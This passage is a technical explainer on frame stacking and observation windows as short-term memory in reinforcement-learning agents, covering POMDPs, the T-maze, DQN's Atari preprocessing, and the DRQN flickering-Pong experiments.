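# Frame stacking and observation windows as short-term memory in reinforcement-learning agents

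## Hidden state, observation histories and where an agent's memory can sit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Many agents choose actions with a neural network that receives the last few observations together. This is called frame stacking, and the stack is also known as an observation window. The stack gives a network with no internal memory a short past to act on. For example, an agent can steer away from a projectile that has vanished from the screen if an earlier frame in its input still shows it. Frame stacking is best known from agents that play Atari 2600 video games, but the idea is much older than those agents.

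### State, observation and history

At each decision step, an agent receives an observation and chooses one action, and the environment then returns a reward and the next observation. A frame is one observation in the form the agent receives it. The state of the environment is the full set of facts that, together with the action, determine the probabilities of what happens next.

In the textbook setting, which Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, lay out, the agent sees the state itself. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a policy maps each state to probabilities over actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This setting is a Markov decision process, and what makes it one is the Markov property: the current input, together with the action, predicts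 what comes next as well as the whole history would. The history is everything the agent has observed and done since the episode (one round of the task) began. As a formula:

P(what comes next | current input, action) = P(what comes next | whole history, action)

Where this equation holds, remembering earlier steps cannot improve the agent's choices.

A single frame of an Atari game often doesn't show the game's full state. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that the state consists of the 128 bytes in the console's memory, but players, human or artificial, see only the screen. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball, one screen shows where the ball is but not where it is going. When the ball is in mid-court, level with the agent's paddle, the paddle should go up if the ball is climbing towards the agent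 and down if it is dropping towards the agent. The picture is the same in both cases, so no rule that takes only this picture as input can be right in both, however large the network that computes it. The preceding frame removes the ambiguity because the ball's displacement between the two frames gives its direction and speed, unless it bounced in between.

Such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has states, actions, transitions and rewards, plus a set of possible observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, calls the difficulty perceptual aliasing, where two states of the world require different actions but produce the same percept. The missing fact can be a past event as well as a velocity. Lin (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning for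 Robots Using Neural Networks*, gives the example of a robot that must open a box, put a gift in, close the box and seal it. If the robot has only its camera image of the closed box, it cannot tell whether the gift is already inside, so it doesn't know whether to open the box or seal it.

Whether a task is partially observable depends on the agent's input as much as on the task. In the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent usually receives the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocities of both. Lin withheld the velocities and supplied one earlier observation and one earlier action instead. The agent still learned to balance the pole, but it needed 206 trials on average (over the best five of six runs), compared with 119 for an agent with no memory that received all four quantities.

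### The T-maze: a cue, a corridor and a turn

In Pong, the useful past is one step old. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* tests agents on much longer gaps with a T-maze, in which a corridor of adjustable length separates the informative observation from the choice that depends on it. The agent starts at one end of the corridor, where a "road sign" indicates whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the other end. At each step it observes a three-bit code, which is 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the goal, 101 throughout the corridor, and 010 at the junction. From the second step on, the current observation therefore doesn't indicate whether the goal is north or south.

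The correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1, and either ends the episode. Each episode places the goal at random, so an agent that ignores the sign can only guess, averaging 1.95 per turn, while an agent that uses it can collect 4 every time. Bakker varied the corridor length from 5 to 70. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) still uses the task, with a corridor length of 75.

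Because the placement is random, the network's weights cannot encode which sign appeared in the current episode, although training over many episodes can adjust them to encode the rule that links each sign to a turn. The "replay memory" of many Atari agents does not help either, because the policy does not use it when choosing an action. It is an archive of past experience from which the training algorithm draws examples.

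The lag is the number of decision steps between an event's last appearance in a frame and the action it influences. It is one step in the Pong example and N steps in a T-maze with a corridor of length N, if the agent walks straight to the junction. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) calls a closely related distance the "correlation horizon" and compares it with the agent's context length, the number of steps the agent's model can process at once. The same task can therefore require long-term memory from an agent with a short context but not from one with a longer context.

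### Three places for the past

"Hidden state" has two meanings in this literature. Lin and McCallum use it for facts about the environment that the agent cannot observe. In work on neural networks, it usually means numbers inside the network that persist from one step to the next, and it has that meaning from here on.

Such a hidden state is one way to carry the cue to the junction. A recurrent network computes its new hidden state from the old one and the current frame, so its output can depend on frames it no longer receives. In the Elman networks that Lin adapted, some internal activations from one step become extra inputs at the next. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network adds learned gates that control when a value is stored, read and erased. In the T-maze, an LSTM could in principle store a single bit at the start and keep it unchanged until the junction. This kind of memory has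 no fixed horizon, though Lin warned that learning to use observations from far in the past is difficult in practice.

An agent can also remember by keeping older frames in its input. The network is feedforward, so its output depends only on its present input. A buffer outside the network holds the *k* most recent frames, joins them into one input and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The window length *k* counts the current frame, so at the junction of a T-maze with a corridor of length N, the stack still contains the sign only if *k* is at least N + 1. The four frames customary in Atari agents therefore allow a corridor of length three at most. Bakker states that an agent cannot use information that has fallen outside a fixed window.

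The environment can also hold visible traces of the past. If the sign at the start also switched on a lamp at the junction, an agent could turn correctly without remembering anything. Agents can leave such traces themselves. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, call this stigmergy, a word from the study of insects, and compare it to putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work. In one of their tasks, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. They gave the agent actions that set and clear a bit, and made the bit part of its next observation. A policy that uses only the current observation can then solve the task by setting the bit at the unloading point, clearing it at the loading point, and driving in the direction the bit indicates. Traces can also exist without a device built for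 the purpose. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines artifacts as observations that give information about the past, such as a path through space, and proves that their presence reduces the information needed to represent a history.

These routes can combine. A window can pass on the effect of an event older than anything it contains, but only while the agent's own behaviour keeps putting that information back into the window. Lin trained a simulated robot to collect two cups on a line. It could sense a cup only in a neighbouring cell, and after picking up the first it had to walk for several steps with nothing in view. One version of the agent received the current observation, the two before it and its last two actions. For part of the walk all three observations were blank, yet this agent occasionally learned the optimal route. According to Lin, it chose the right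 direction just after picking up the first cup, then kept going in the direction of its recent actions. Each step copied that direction into the next window. When Lin forced the robot to walk the other way for a few steps, it carried on in the wrong direction.

### Memory as a difference in behaviour

Because the past can affect an action in such different ways, it helps to define memory without specifying how. Two histories match if they end in the same current frame but differ in what came before. An agent uses memory of an event if its action differs between matched histories that differ in that event. If the policy chooses actions at random, the action probabilities must differ, since two samples from the same distribution can differ by chance.

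Two T-maze episodes that begin with different frames, 011 and 110, both show the frame 010 at the junction. An agent that turns north in one and south in the other uses memory of the sign. An agent that always turns north does not, although it is right half the time. Under this definition, the memory need not be useful, so an agent that took the wrong turn every time would also qualify. But the memory must affect the agent's actions, so a network that carried the bit to the junction and never acted on it would not.

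A feedforward policy with a stack of four frames can pass the test in a corridor of length three. At the junction, its input is 011, 101, 101, 010 in one episode and 110, 101, 101, 010 in the other. Because the inputs differ, a well-trained network will produce different actions. Yet the network keeps nothing between steps. Wiping every activation after each action would not change its behaviour, and the same four frames presented an hour later would yield the same action probabilities.

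Whether the agent has a memory depends on where one draws its boundary. The two cases do not match for the network alone, because its present inputs differ, but they do match for the network and its buffer together, and that combined system has a memory. Peshkin and colleagues make the same division when they describe a memoryless policy and a set of memory bits as components of one agent. "Window memory" is a useful term for the frame-stacked case, where an action depends on a past event that reaches the agent only through older frames in its input.

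While the lamp at the junction is lit, the current frames of the two episodes differ, so the histories do not match and a correct turn is no evidence of memory. Removing the lamp makes the histories match, and an agent that relied on the lamp will then behave the same way after either sign.

An agent that responds to something no longer on the screen may be remembering it or reacting to a visible trace it left behind. Unless visible traces have been ruled out, the behaviour does not establish that the action depends on the past. Matched histories can establish that dependence, but not that the network has formed a lasting internal record of the event. Window memory ends when the last frame showing the event leaves the stack, unless something like the robot's direction of travel renews it, whereas a recurrent network may keep responding for much longer. A feedforward network has no activations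 that persist between steps, so researchers cannot find its memory by searching for them. A reaction to a lasting trace depends on the present scene and will disappear if the trace does, however recent the event. Experiments can distinguish these cases by separately altering the older frames, the hidden state or the visible scene.

### From fixed windows to adaptive ones

Observation windows predate their use in video games. McCallum traces the formal version, which includes earlier percepts and actions in the agent's state, to 1978 work on decision and control. Speech recognition had also used networks with a sliding window before Lin adopted them. In reinforcement learning, the usual early reference is Lin and Mitchell (1992). Kaelbling, in *Finite-history-window Approach*, credits them with using a fixed-width window to learn pole balancing, and Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*,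 describes their method as the simplest way to estimate a state with memory.

Lin had doubts about observation windows because a designer may not know the right width in advance, and a wide window requires a large input layer that needs many training examples. He also expected windows to work less well for control than for speech. A speech recording contains the patterns the network has to find, while a control agent has to find patterns generated by its own actions, which are often close to random early in learning.

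McCallum objected to using a fixed window width. In a method that stores a separate entry for each distinct window, every unneeded step of history multiplies the number of entries, while a window that is too short leaves the aliasing in place. Most tasks also need different amounts of memory at different moments. In the T-maze, an extreme case, the agent needs no memory in the corridor but N steps of it at the junction. McCallum's Nearest Sequence Memory therefore stores the agent's experience as one long chain of actions, percepts and rewards. To choose an action, the agent searches the chain for earlier moments whose preceding steps match its most recent ones, favours those with the longest unbroken match, and averages the reward estimates attached to them. The length of history it uses can thus vary. On Lin's two-cup task, Nearest Sequence Memory reached good performance in about 15 trials,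 compared with about 100 for Lin's recurrent network, but it did not always find the best policy.

A successor, Utile Suffix Memory, arranged histories in a tree to separate differences that help predict reward from those that are just noise. Kaelbling reports excellent results with it in a complex driving simulation. According to Bakker, McCallum's variable window has difficulty discovering long dependencies in tasks such as the T-maze, which offer no short ones to build on, because the window starts with no history and deepens step by step.

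The fixed window nevertheless became the common choice for Atari. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues trace frame stacking there to 2013 work by Bellemare and others. They note that the 2015 deep Q-network, which learned Atari games from their screens, took the last four frames as input.

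## How a frame stack is built and what a network reads from it

The four-frame input of most Atari agents comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward the agent can expect after each possible action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented the first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), and a 2015 paper from the same laboratory, DeepMind, changed some details of the input. In theory, the 2013 version treats the whole sequence of images and actions since the start of the game as the state, which restores the Markov property. But a neural network cannot easily take a history of arbitrary length as input, so Mnih and colleagues used only the last four frames and left out the past actions.

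### From console screens to a stack of four

The Atari 2600 draws 60 screens a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in a palette of 128 colours. Many papers call these raw screens "frames" as well, which makes their descriptions easy to misread.

The agent chooses an action on every fourth screen, and the emulator repeats that action until the next choice, which makes 15 decisions per second of play. Mnih and colleagues adopted this "frame skipping" because running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network. It lets the agent play roughly four times as many games in the same time.

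Skipping screens can hide objects from an agent. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, the lasers blink, and an agent that looked at every fourth screen never saw them. Mnih and colleagues therefore held actions for three screens instead of four in that game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) traces such blinking to limits in the console's hardware. Games could draw an object on every other screen and rely on the slowly fading phosphors in 1970s televisions to keep it visible. An emulator lacks this afterglow, so the 2015 version of DQN compares two successive screens and keeps the larger value at each pixel. A bright object drawn on only one of the two screens therefore still appears in the result. This pixelwise maximum is itself a memory, one raw screen long.

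The agent then converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues first shrank the screen to 110 by 84 and then cropped a square around the playing area. The 2015 version scales the whole screen and so keeps the score in the picture, according to a blog post by danieltakeshi that reconstructs the steps using an open-source reimplementation. This matters for memory because the score display shows the points won so far, so an agent that receives it could in principle react to a past success without remembering it.

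Shrinking frames can also remove details that a longer window cannot recover. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a step for the game Venture because ordinary resizing would smooth away the small bright dot that represents the player.

Finally, the agent joins its last four frames into one input of 84 by 84 by 4 numbers. The frames take the place of the red, green and blue channels in a colour photograph, so each position in the image has four brightness values, one per frame. The window advances one frame at a time. The first full input contains frames 1 to 4 and the next contains frames 2 to 5, so successive inputs share three frames.

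At the start of an episode there are no earlier frames, and implementations fill the empty slots differently. The agents in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) receive zeros there for the first three steps, while Parr (2022), in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh*, repeats the first frame. This makes a slight difference to the network, which can recognize the start of an episode from all-zero frames but can't distinguish repeated frames from a scene in which nothing has moved for three decision steps.

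### How far back four frames reach

The table numbers the raw screens backwards from the newest, which is 0, and applies to an agent that holds each action for four screens and takes the maximum over the last two.

| Frame in the stack | Raw screens it combines | Age of its newest screen |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 and −1 | 0 |
| One decision step back | −4 and −5 | 4 screens, 0.07 seconds |
| Two decision steps back | −8 and −9 | 8 screens, 0.13 seconds |
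| Three decision steps back | −12 and −13 | 12 screens, 0.20 seconds |

The oldest frame in the stack is therefore three decision steps, or about a fifth of a second, old when the agent chooses an action. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives a similar list of paired screens. Castro concludes that most Atari agents do not act in a purely Markovian way, and that researchers should treat the benchmark as a POMDP, with skipping, pooling and stacking as ways of coping with information missing from a single observation.

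*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes the input as a history of 16 screens, which is about right for that fifth of a second of play. But the maximum uses only two screens out of every four, so eight of the 16 never reach the network, and a flash that lasts a single screen has an even chance of being missed.

How far back a stack reaches also depends on how long the agent holds each action. In the 2013 version of Space Invaders, the oldest frame was nine screens old, or 0.15 seconds. The blog post by danieltakeshi also describes an OpenAI version of the Atari games that held each action for two, three or four screens at random. With four frames, the oldest was between 6 and 12 screens old, and the stack didn't record the spacing. The same displacement between frames could therefore come from an object moving at one speed for four screens or at twice that speed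 for two.

### The stack as a recurrent memory with fixed weights

The buffer that holds the frames follows a rule that one can write in the same form as a recurrent network. Let o_t be the frame at decision step t, written as a list of its 7,056 pixel values, and let h_t be the content of the buffer once that frame has arrived. Then

h_t = S h_(t−1) + E o_t

The matrix E copies the new frame into the first slot. The matrix S moves the content of every slot to the next one and discards the content of the last. For four frames, where I stands for "copy unchanged" and 0 for "nothing", the two matrices are:

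```
      0 0 0 0            I
S  =  I 0 0 0      E  =  0
      0 I 0 0            0
      0 0 I 0            0
```

Engineers call a device of this kind a shift register. Applying S once empties the first slot, applying it twice empties the first two, and after four applications nothing remains, so S^4 = 0. For a window of length k, S^k = 0. Substituting the rule into itself shows what follows for the content of the buffer:

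h_t = E o_t + S E o_(t−1) + S^2 E o_(t−2) + S^3 E o_(t−3) + S^4 h_(t−4)

The last term is zero, whatever the buffer held four steps ago. An event that appears in only one frame is therefore in the network's input at lags 0 to 3 but not at lag 4. In general, the longest lag at which the event is still in the input is k − 1, the same limit seen earlier in the T-maze.

An ordinary recurrent network updates its state with an equation of the same form, h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U o_t), where f is some nonlinear function, but training adjusts W and U, while S and E never change. The two also lose information differently. A four-frame stack retains every pixel of a frame for three steps and nothing at the fourth. A single recurrent unit that keeps, for example, 90% of its value at each step retains 73% of what it stored after three steps and 12% after twenty, but the value never becomes exactly zero.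 An LSTM can in principle avoid this gradual fading.

"Feedforward" therefore describes the network, not the whole agent. *Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) defines a memory function as one that takes the memory's previous content and the latest observation, action and reward, and returns the new content. The agent then acts on the memory and the current observation. Both a shift register and a recurrent network fit this definition, and the paper accordingly describes DQN as an agent that can store its last four observations perfectly.

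Frame stacking simplifies training. DQN learns from single moments drawn at random from its stored past play, and each comes with its complete stack of four frames, so the training algorithm can reproduce exactly what the network received. With a recurrent network, as Parr points out, the algorithm would have to recompute a potentially long sequence of earlier hidden states. Researchers avoid this with approximations, such as setting the hidden state to zero at the start of each sample, but these add noise to what the network learns from.

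The buffer described here holds only images, whereas Lin's pole-balancing agent also received its previous action. Leaving out the action can matter in a common variant of the Atari games called "sticky actions", in which the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. The outcome then depends partly on an action that is missing from the stack, and the network can only infer that action from how objects have moved.

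### Reading motion from pixel positions

The first layer of the network is the only one that receives the frames separately. In the 2015 network, as Parr describes it, this layer has 32 filters. Each covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and slides across the image four pixels at a time. A filter has a separate grid of 64 weights for each of the four frames, 256 in all. At each position, it multiplies every pixel by the corresponding weight and adds up the 256 results. The layer then replaces any negative sum with zero and passes the results on.

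Suppose a ball is one bright pixel (value 1) moving horizontally across a black background (value 0), in a patch whose columns are numbered 1 to 8. Suppose also that a filter's weights equal the column number on the current frame, the negative of the column number on the preceding frame, and zero on the two oldest frames. The weighted sum of the pixels is then the ball's current column minus its column one step earlier.

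| Column one step earlier | Column now | Sum | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | right, 2 columns per step |
| 5 | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | left, 2 columns per step |
| 2 | 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | right, 4 columns per step |
| 4 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | none |

The sign of the sum gives the direction of motion and its size gives the speed, neither of which a filter on a single frame could detect. Because the layer replaces negative sums with zero, this filter responds only to motion to the right, but a second filter with all its signs reversed responds to motion to the left. Anything that stands still cancels out because its pixels are multiplied by the same weight twice, with opposite signs.

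One such filter does not measure speed reliably. A ball half as bright gives half the output at the same speed, and two moving balls in one patch give the sum of their velocities. If the ball was outside the patch one step earlier, the filter returns its position instead of its speed. A trained network can use other filters and overlapping patches to resolve these cases, and it need not compute velocity in the first layer. One filter could locate the ball in the current frame and another could locate it in an older frame, and a later layer could compare the two positions.

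Frame skipping makes the comparison easier. Shrinking the screen from 160 to 84 columns roughly halves horizontal movement, so a ball that moves one column per raw screen shifts by only about half a pixel between adjacent screens, but by about two pixels over four. In the blog post, danieltakeshi also argues that four consecutive screens of Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, would show too little motion, especially after shrinking.

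Taking the pixelwise maximum of two screens also leaves a trace of motion within a single frame. A fast, bright ball appears at its positions on both screens, so it looks double or stretched. The length of this smear suggests the ball's speed, and its slant suggests the line of travel. But the smear doesn't show which way the ball is moving along that line, because the maximum is the same whichever screen came first.

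A third frame adds information about changes in velocity. The change is the sum of a ball's column numbers, weighted by 1 for the current frame, −2 for the preceding one and 1 for the one before that. A ball at columns 2, 4 and 6 gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, so it is moving steadily. A ball at columns 2, 5 and 6 gives 6 − 10 + 2 = −2, so it is slowing down.

A bounce shows why a third frame can matter. Suppose a ball travels two columns per step toward a wall at column 7. It moves from column 4 to column 6. In the next step it covers one column to the wall and one column back, so it is at column 6 again. The ball appears to be at rest in the last two frames, although it is now moving left. The frame before them, with the ball at column 4, shows that it was moving right, so it must have hit the wall.

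Estimating velocity, the usual reason for stacking, takes only two frames. The fourth frame could reveal a change in acceleration, but it is more obviously useful as a spare. If an object is missing from one frame because it is covered or blinking, the network can still locate it from the other three.

### Two frames compared by hand

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tested how much one extra frame helps a linear agent without a deep network. The agent represented the screen as a long list of yes-or-no features and estimated each action's value by adding the learned weights of the features present.

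The agent divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which colours each tile contained. One set of features described pairs of colours on the current screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. A second set compared two moments. One of its features was present if white appeared two tiles to the right of where white had been five raw screens earlier. The agent held each action for five screens, so this comparison went back one decision step and the window was two frames long. The filter in the example above obtains the displacement by subtraction, whereas this agent has a separate time-offset feature for every combination of displacement and colour pair, more than 13 million in total.

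Liang and colleagues trained each agent 24 times per game, for 200 million raw screens each time, and tested every trained agent in 499 games. The version with time-offset features had the higher average score in 40 of 49 games. These are the averages in the nine games they used for tuning, as Liang and colleagues report them:

| Game | Current screen only | With time-offset features |
|---|---|---|
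| Asterix | 8,194.3 | 8,928.8 |
| Beam Rider | 1,686.9 | 1,808.9 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| Enduro | 34.9 | 207.7 |
| Freeway | 23.8 | 29.1 |
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 |
| Q*bert | 3,647.8 | 3,608.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,366.1 | 1,636.5 |
| Space Invaders | 505.1 | 582.9 |

The gains in Breakout, Pong and Enduro are large. The gains in Asterix and Beam Rider are small compared with the variation between training runs, and there is no gain in Q*bert. The extra features tripled the length of the feature list, so part of the improvement might have come from having more adjustable weights rather than from information about the past.

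Surprisingly, the Pong agent won by 20 points to 9 on average even with no access to the past, though it scored worse because it could not see velocity. It may have won because keeping the paddle level with the ball is a decent strategy that requires only the ball's current position. A high score in a game with hidden information is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses the past.

In Enduro, a racing game, the value of an older screen may also depend on how episodes begin. The agent without time-offset features scored 240.5 in an earlier test, where every episode began the same way. In the later test, each episode began with a random number of steps in which the agent did nothing, and Liang and colleagues suspect that this variation hurt it. The two tests also differed in training length and available actions, so the comparison is loose. But the explanation makes sense because, as Machado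 and colleagues note, the original games are fully deterministic. An agent that always starts from the same point and acts in the same way sees the same screens in the same order, so a single screen may be enough to identify the past that led to it. Random starts break this link, so the older screen becomes useful.

### What trained networks take from the older frames

A deep network receives the older frames whether or not they are useful, and training determines how much weight they get. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) examined this in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained on 55 Atari games with seven algorithms. All the agents had the same convolutional layers and four-frame input.

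Such and colleagues measured the average absolute size of the first-layer weights on each frame and divided it by the average for the current frame. In DQN and three other gradient-based algorithms (Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C), older frames had smaller weights than the current one. In two evolutionary algorithms, which change the weights at random and keep the changes that raise the score, the weights on past and current frames did not clearly differ. One of these algorithms shrinks its weights during training, as some gradient-based methods do, so shrinking alone cannot explain the smaller weights on older frames. Such and colleagues suggest that the current frame has more influence on the gradients through which the network learns from reward.

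The evolved agents' even distribution of weight across the four frames may simply be left over from their random starting weights, so it is not good evidence that they remember more. Random weights are also equally large on all four frames, and Such and colleagues found the filters of the evolved agents less regular than those of the others. An old frame can matter even if its weights are small. Such and colleagues observed that many learned filters repeat a similar pattern across the four frames, with less intensity in the older ones. Such a filter would turn a moving ball into a trail that is brightest at the ball's current position and fades towards its earlier ones. Later layers could read the direction of travel from that fading. If all four weights were equal, the trail would look the same in both directions. The collection also contains first-layer filters that respond to blinking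 objects, which cannot be identified from a single frame. Hausknecht and Stone inspected the filters of a ten-frame network for signs of motion as part of their flickering-screen experiments.

Dann and colleagues trained DQN on 49 games, recorded 10,000 episodes of each, and estimated how much better the agent's action can be predicted when the preceding moment is added to the current screen. They then added the moment before that, and then one more. The measure is conditional mutual information, which is zero if the earlier moment adds nothing to the prediction. To exclude chance results, they repeated each estimate 100 times with the actions replaced by random draws, and counted a result only if it reached the top 5% of those estimates.

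Such and colleagues report that the behavioural measure identified eight games in which DQN used memory. They then ranked the games by the size of DQN's weights on the older frames relative to the current one. Three of the top four games in this ranking were among the eight, as were six of the top twelve. If the ranking were unrelated to the behavioural measure, about two of the eight would be expected in the top twelve. The agreement suggests that weight size is a crude but informative measure of how much a network relies on past frames.

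In the remaining forty or so games, the older frames made no detectable difference to the prediction, but the networks may still have used them. Dann and colleagues watched the agents play without altering their inputs, so their method can detect an older frame's influence only if the same current screen recurs with different pasts. This may seldom happen in a nearly deterministic game when the agent has a settled strategy. For example, if the ball is always descending when it reaches a certain point, an observer can predict the action from the current screen alone, even if the network chooses it by comparing two frames.

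### Shorter stacks, and the agents of 2025 and 2026

Training agents without the older frames is the most direct way to find out what those frames contribute. Castro varied the number of stacked frames and the number of skipped screens for DQN on Atari-5, a selection of five games meant to represent the full set, with five training runs per setting. Castro reports that these choices "can have a big impact on performance" and takes this as evidence that the games, as agents usually receive them, are not Markov decision processes. The inference is reasonable for stacking. If the current frame revealed everything relevant, older frames would add no information, although they could still make learning easier or harder. The inference is less direct for skipping, because skipping also changes how often the agent can act.

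Mnih and colleagues did not compare four frames with other window lengths in 2013, and some later work has questioned the number. *PPO Dash* (2019) starts from the hypothesis that most environments do not need four. Its agent, which can walk, turn and jump, performed about equally well with one earlier frame as with two, so the final version kept only one, in grayscale. This fits the argument from pixel positions, in which the second frame supplies the velocity and further frames add refinements. But the result covers one agent in one environment, and it comes from an attempt to make the input smaller, not from a systematic study of memory.

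Stack length can also matter in parts of an agent other than the policy. *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) compares single frames with stacks of four in curiosity modules, which reward an agent for reaching situations that the module predicts poorly. Two of the four modules tested became unstable and led to lower scores when they received single frames. The other two, including the flow-based module, which compares two consecutive frames, worked about equally well with either input.

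The four-frame stack has remained the standard. In 2025, Castro gave the default settings as four stacked frames, four skipped screens and a maximum over the last two screens. *JAXtari* (2026), a faster version of the Atari environment, uses the same three settings for agents that learn from pixels. It can also replace the image with a list of the properties of the objects on the screen, and it stacks four of these lists as well. If the lists include an object's position, the difference between its positions in two lists gives its velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends stacking as a way to infer movement without a recurrent model but calls it "only short memory".

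*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* gives its agent a fifth frame during the second phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to collect keys and avoid enemies across many rooms. This frame shows the moment when the agent last received a reward. It stays in place until the next reward replaces it, instead of moving through the shift register, so it may be hundreds of steps old rather than at most k − 1. The rule for storing and overwriting the frame resembles what the gates of an LSTM do, but the designers wrote the rule, so the agent did not have to learn it.

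### Velocity painted into the image

CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI built to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen, shows the character's velocity in each frame. The game paints small squares in a corner of the image, and their shade depends on how fast the character is moving horizontally and vertically. A network can therefore read the velocity from a single frame, without a stack.

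Without the squares that show velocity in CoinRun, a frame could look the same whether the character was rising or falling through a given height. Like the lamp at the T-maze junction, the squares put this information in the current observation, so an agent that reacts to the character's velocity is not necessarily using the past.

The painted cue is narrower than a stack because it covers only one quantity that the designers chose in advance. It does not show the direction of other moving objects or record objects that have left the screen. Two stacked frames would show the motion of everything visible in both, and would still contain an object for one step after it disappeared.

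## The flickering-screen experiments: recurrent and frame-stacked agents compared

To compare a frame stack with a recurrent network, Hausknecht and Stone needed games in which four frames were not enough. They looked at the 49 Atari games that DQN had played in 2015 and could not identify one. Blackjack would have qualified because the dealer's cards are face down, but the emulator did not support it. They therefore replaced game screens with blank ones at random.

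Hausknecht and Stone's study exists in two versions. The first, for a 2015 symposium of the AAAI, an artificial-intelligence society, compares three agents on flickering Pong and analyses their activations. The later revision leaves out the comparison and the analysis, and adds an agent with both a frame stack and a recurrent layer. The scores are the same in both versions.

### One frame and a recurrent layer

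In DQN, three convolutional layers turn the stack into 3,136 features, a fully connected layer of 512 units combines them, and a final layer estimates the value of each action. Hausknecht and Stone created the Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN) by replacing the fully connected layer with an LSTM layer of 512 units and cutting the input to a single frame. DRQN's convolutional layers receive only one frame at a time, so they can locate the ball in Pong but cannot detect motion, and any comparison across time has to happen in the LSTM.

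The two layers have the same number of units but different numbers of weights. The fully connected layer has about 1.6 million (3,136 × 512). A standard LSTM has about 7.5 million (4 × 512 × (3,136 + 512)), because it computes three gates and a candidate value for each unit, using both the features and its own previous output. DRQN therefore differs from DQN in capacity as well as in where it stores information from earlier frames.

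Hausknecht and Stone chose this design after trying several on Beam Rider, a shooting game. Replacing the fully connected layer with an LSTM worked much better than adding the LSTM on top of it, perhaps because an LSTM in that position receives the convolutional features directly.

Unlike DQN, DRQN has to learn from sequences of frames. Hausknecht and Stone tried replaying a stored episode from its beginning, carrying the hidden state forward throughout, and also tried starting at a random point in an episode with the hidden state set to zero and continuing for ten steps. The two methods gave similar results, and all the reported scores come from the ten-step method. Hausknecht and Stone acknowledge that with this method the LSTM has difficulty learning dependencies that span more than ten steps.

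In their timing tests, a backward pass (the part of training that computes how to change the weights) took 77.3 milliseconds for DRQN over ten steps, compared with 26.7 for a DQN with a ten-frame stack. A forward pass took 2.5 milliseconds for DRQN and 9.0 for the stack. The recurrent agent is slower to train, but it runs faster because it processes only one new frame at each step.

### What blanking does to a stack

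In the flickering games, each frame has a 50% chance of being blank. The number of visible frames in a stack therefore follows the same distribution as the number of heads in *k* coin tosses, and the chance that at least two frames are visible is

P(at least two visible) = 1 − (k + 1) / 2^k

| Visible frames | Four-frame stack | Ten-frame stack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 = 6.3% | 1/1,024 = 0.1% |
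| Exactly one | 4/16 = 25.0% | 10/1,024 = 1.0% |
| At least two | 11/16 = 68.8% | 1,013/1,024 = 98.9% |
| At least three | 5/16 = 31.3% | 968/1,024 = 94.5% |

An agent needs at least two visible frames to estimate the ball's velocity, so in 5 of every 16 decisions a four-frame agent can only guess which way the ball is moving. In 1 of 16, about once a second at the usual 15 decisions per second, all four frames are blank. Counting back from the present, the second visible frame is on average the fourth, the oldest in the stack, so a four-frame window is often too short for this task.

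A ten-frame stack contains fewer than two visible frames in only 1.1% of decisions. Missing information can therefore explain much of the four-frame agent's trouble with flickering Pong, but very little of the ten-frame agent's.

### Flickering Pong

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. The agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Hausknecht and Stone trained DRQN, a four-frame DQN and a ten-frame DQN on the flickering version. The ten-frame DQN did better than the four-frame one but still struggled to reach positive scores, while DRQN regularly scored above 10.

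The ten-frame agent's result is puzzling because its input nearly always contained enough information to work out the ball's velocity. Hausknecht and Stone conclude that DRQN makes better use of the same history, but they do not explain how. One likely reason is that blanking keeps changing which slots of the stack contain that information.

The filter from the previous section subtracts the ball's column one step earlier from its current column. With flicker, both frames are visible in only a quarter of stacks. In another quarter, only the current frame is visible, and the filter returns the ball's column number, which looks like fast motion to the right. In the remaining half, the current frame is blank, and the output after the layer's cut-off at zero is zero whether or not the ball is moving. To use the two latest visible frames wherever they are in the stack, the network would need a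 comparison for each of the 45 pairs of slots. It would also have to account for the gap between the frames, because a displacement of four columns means four columns per step between adjacent frames but only one per step between frames four steps apart.

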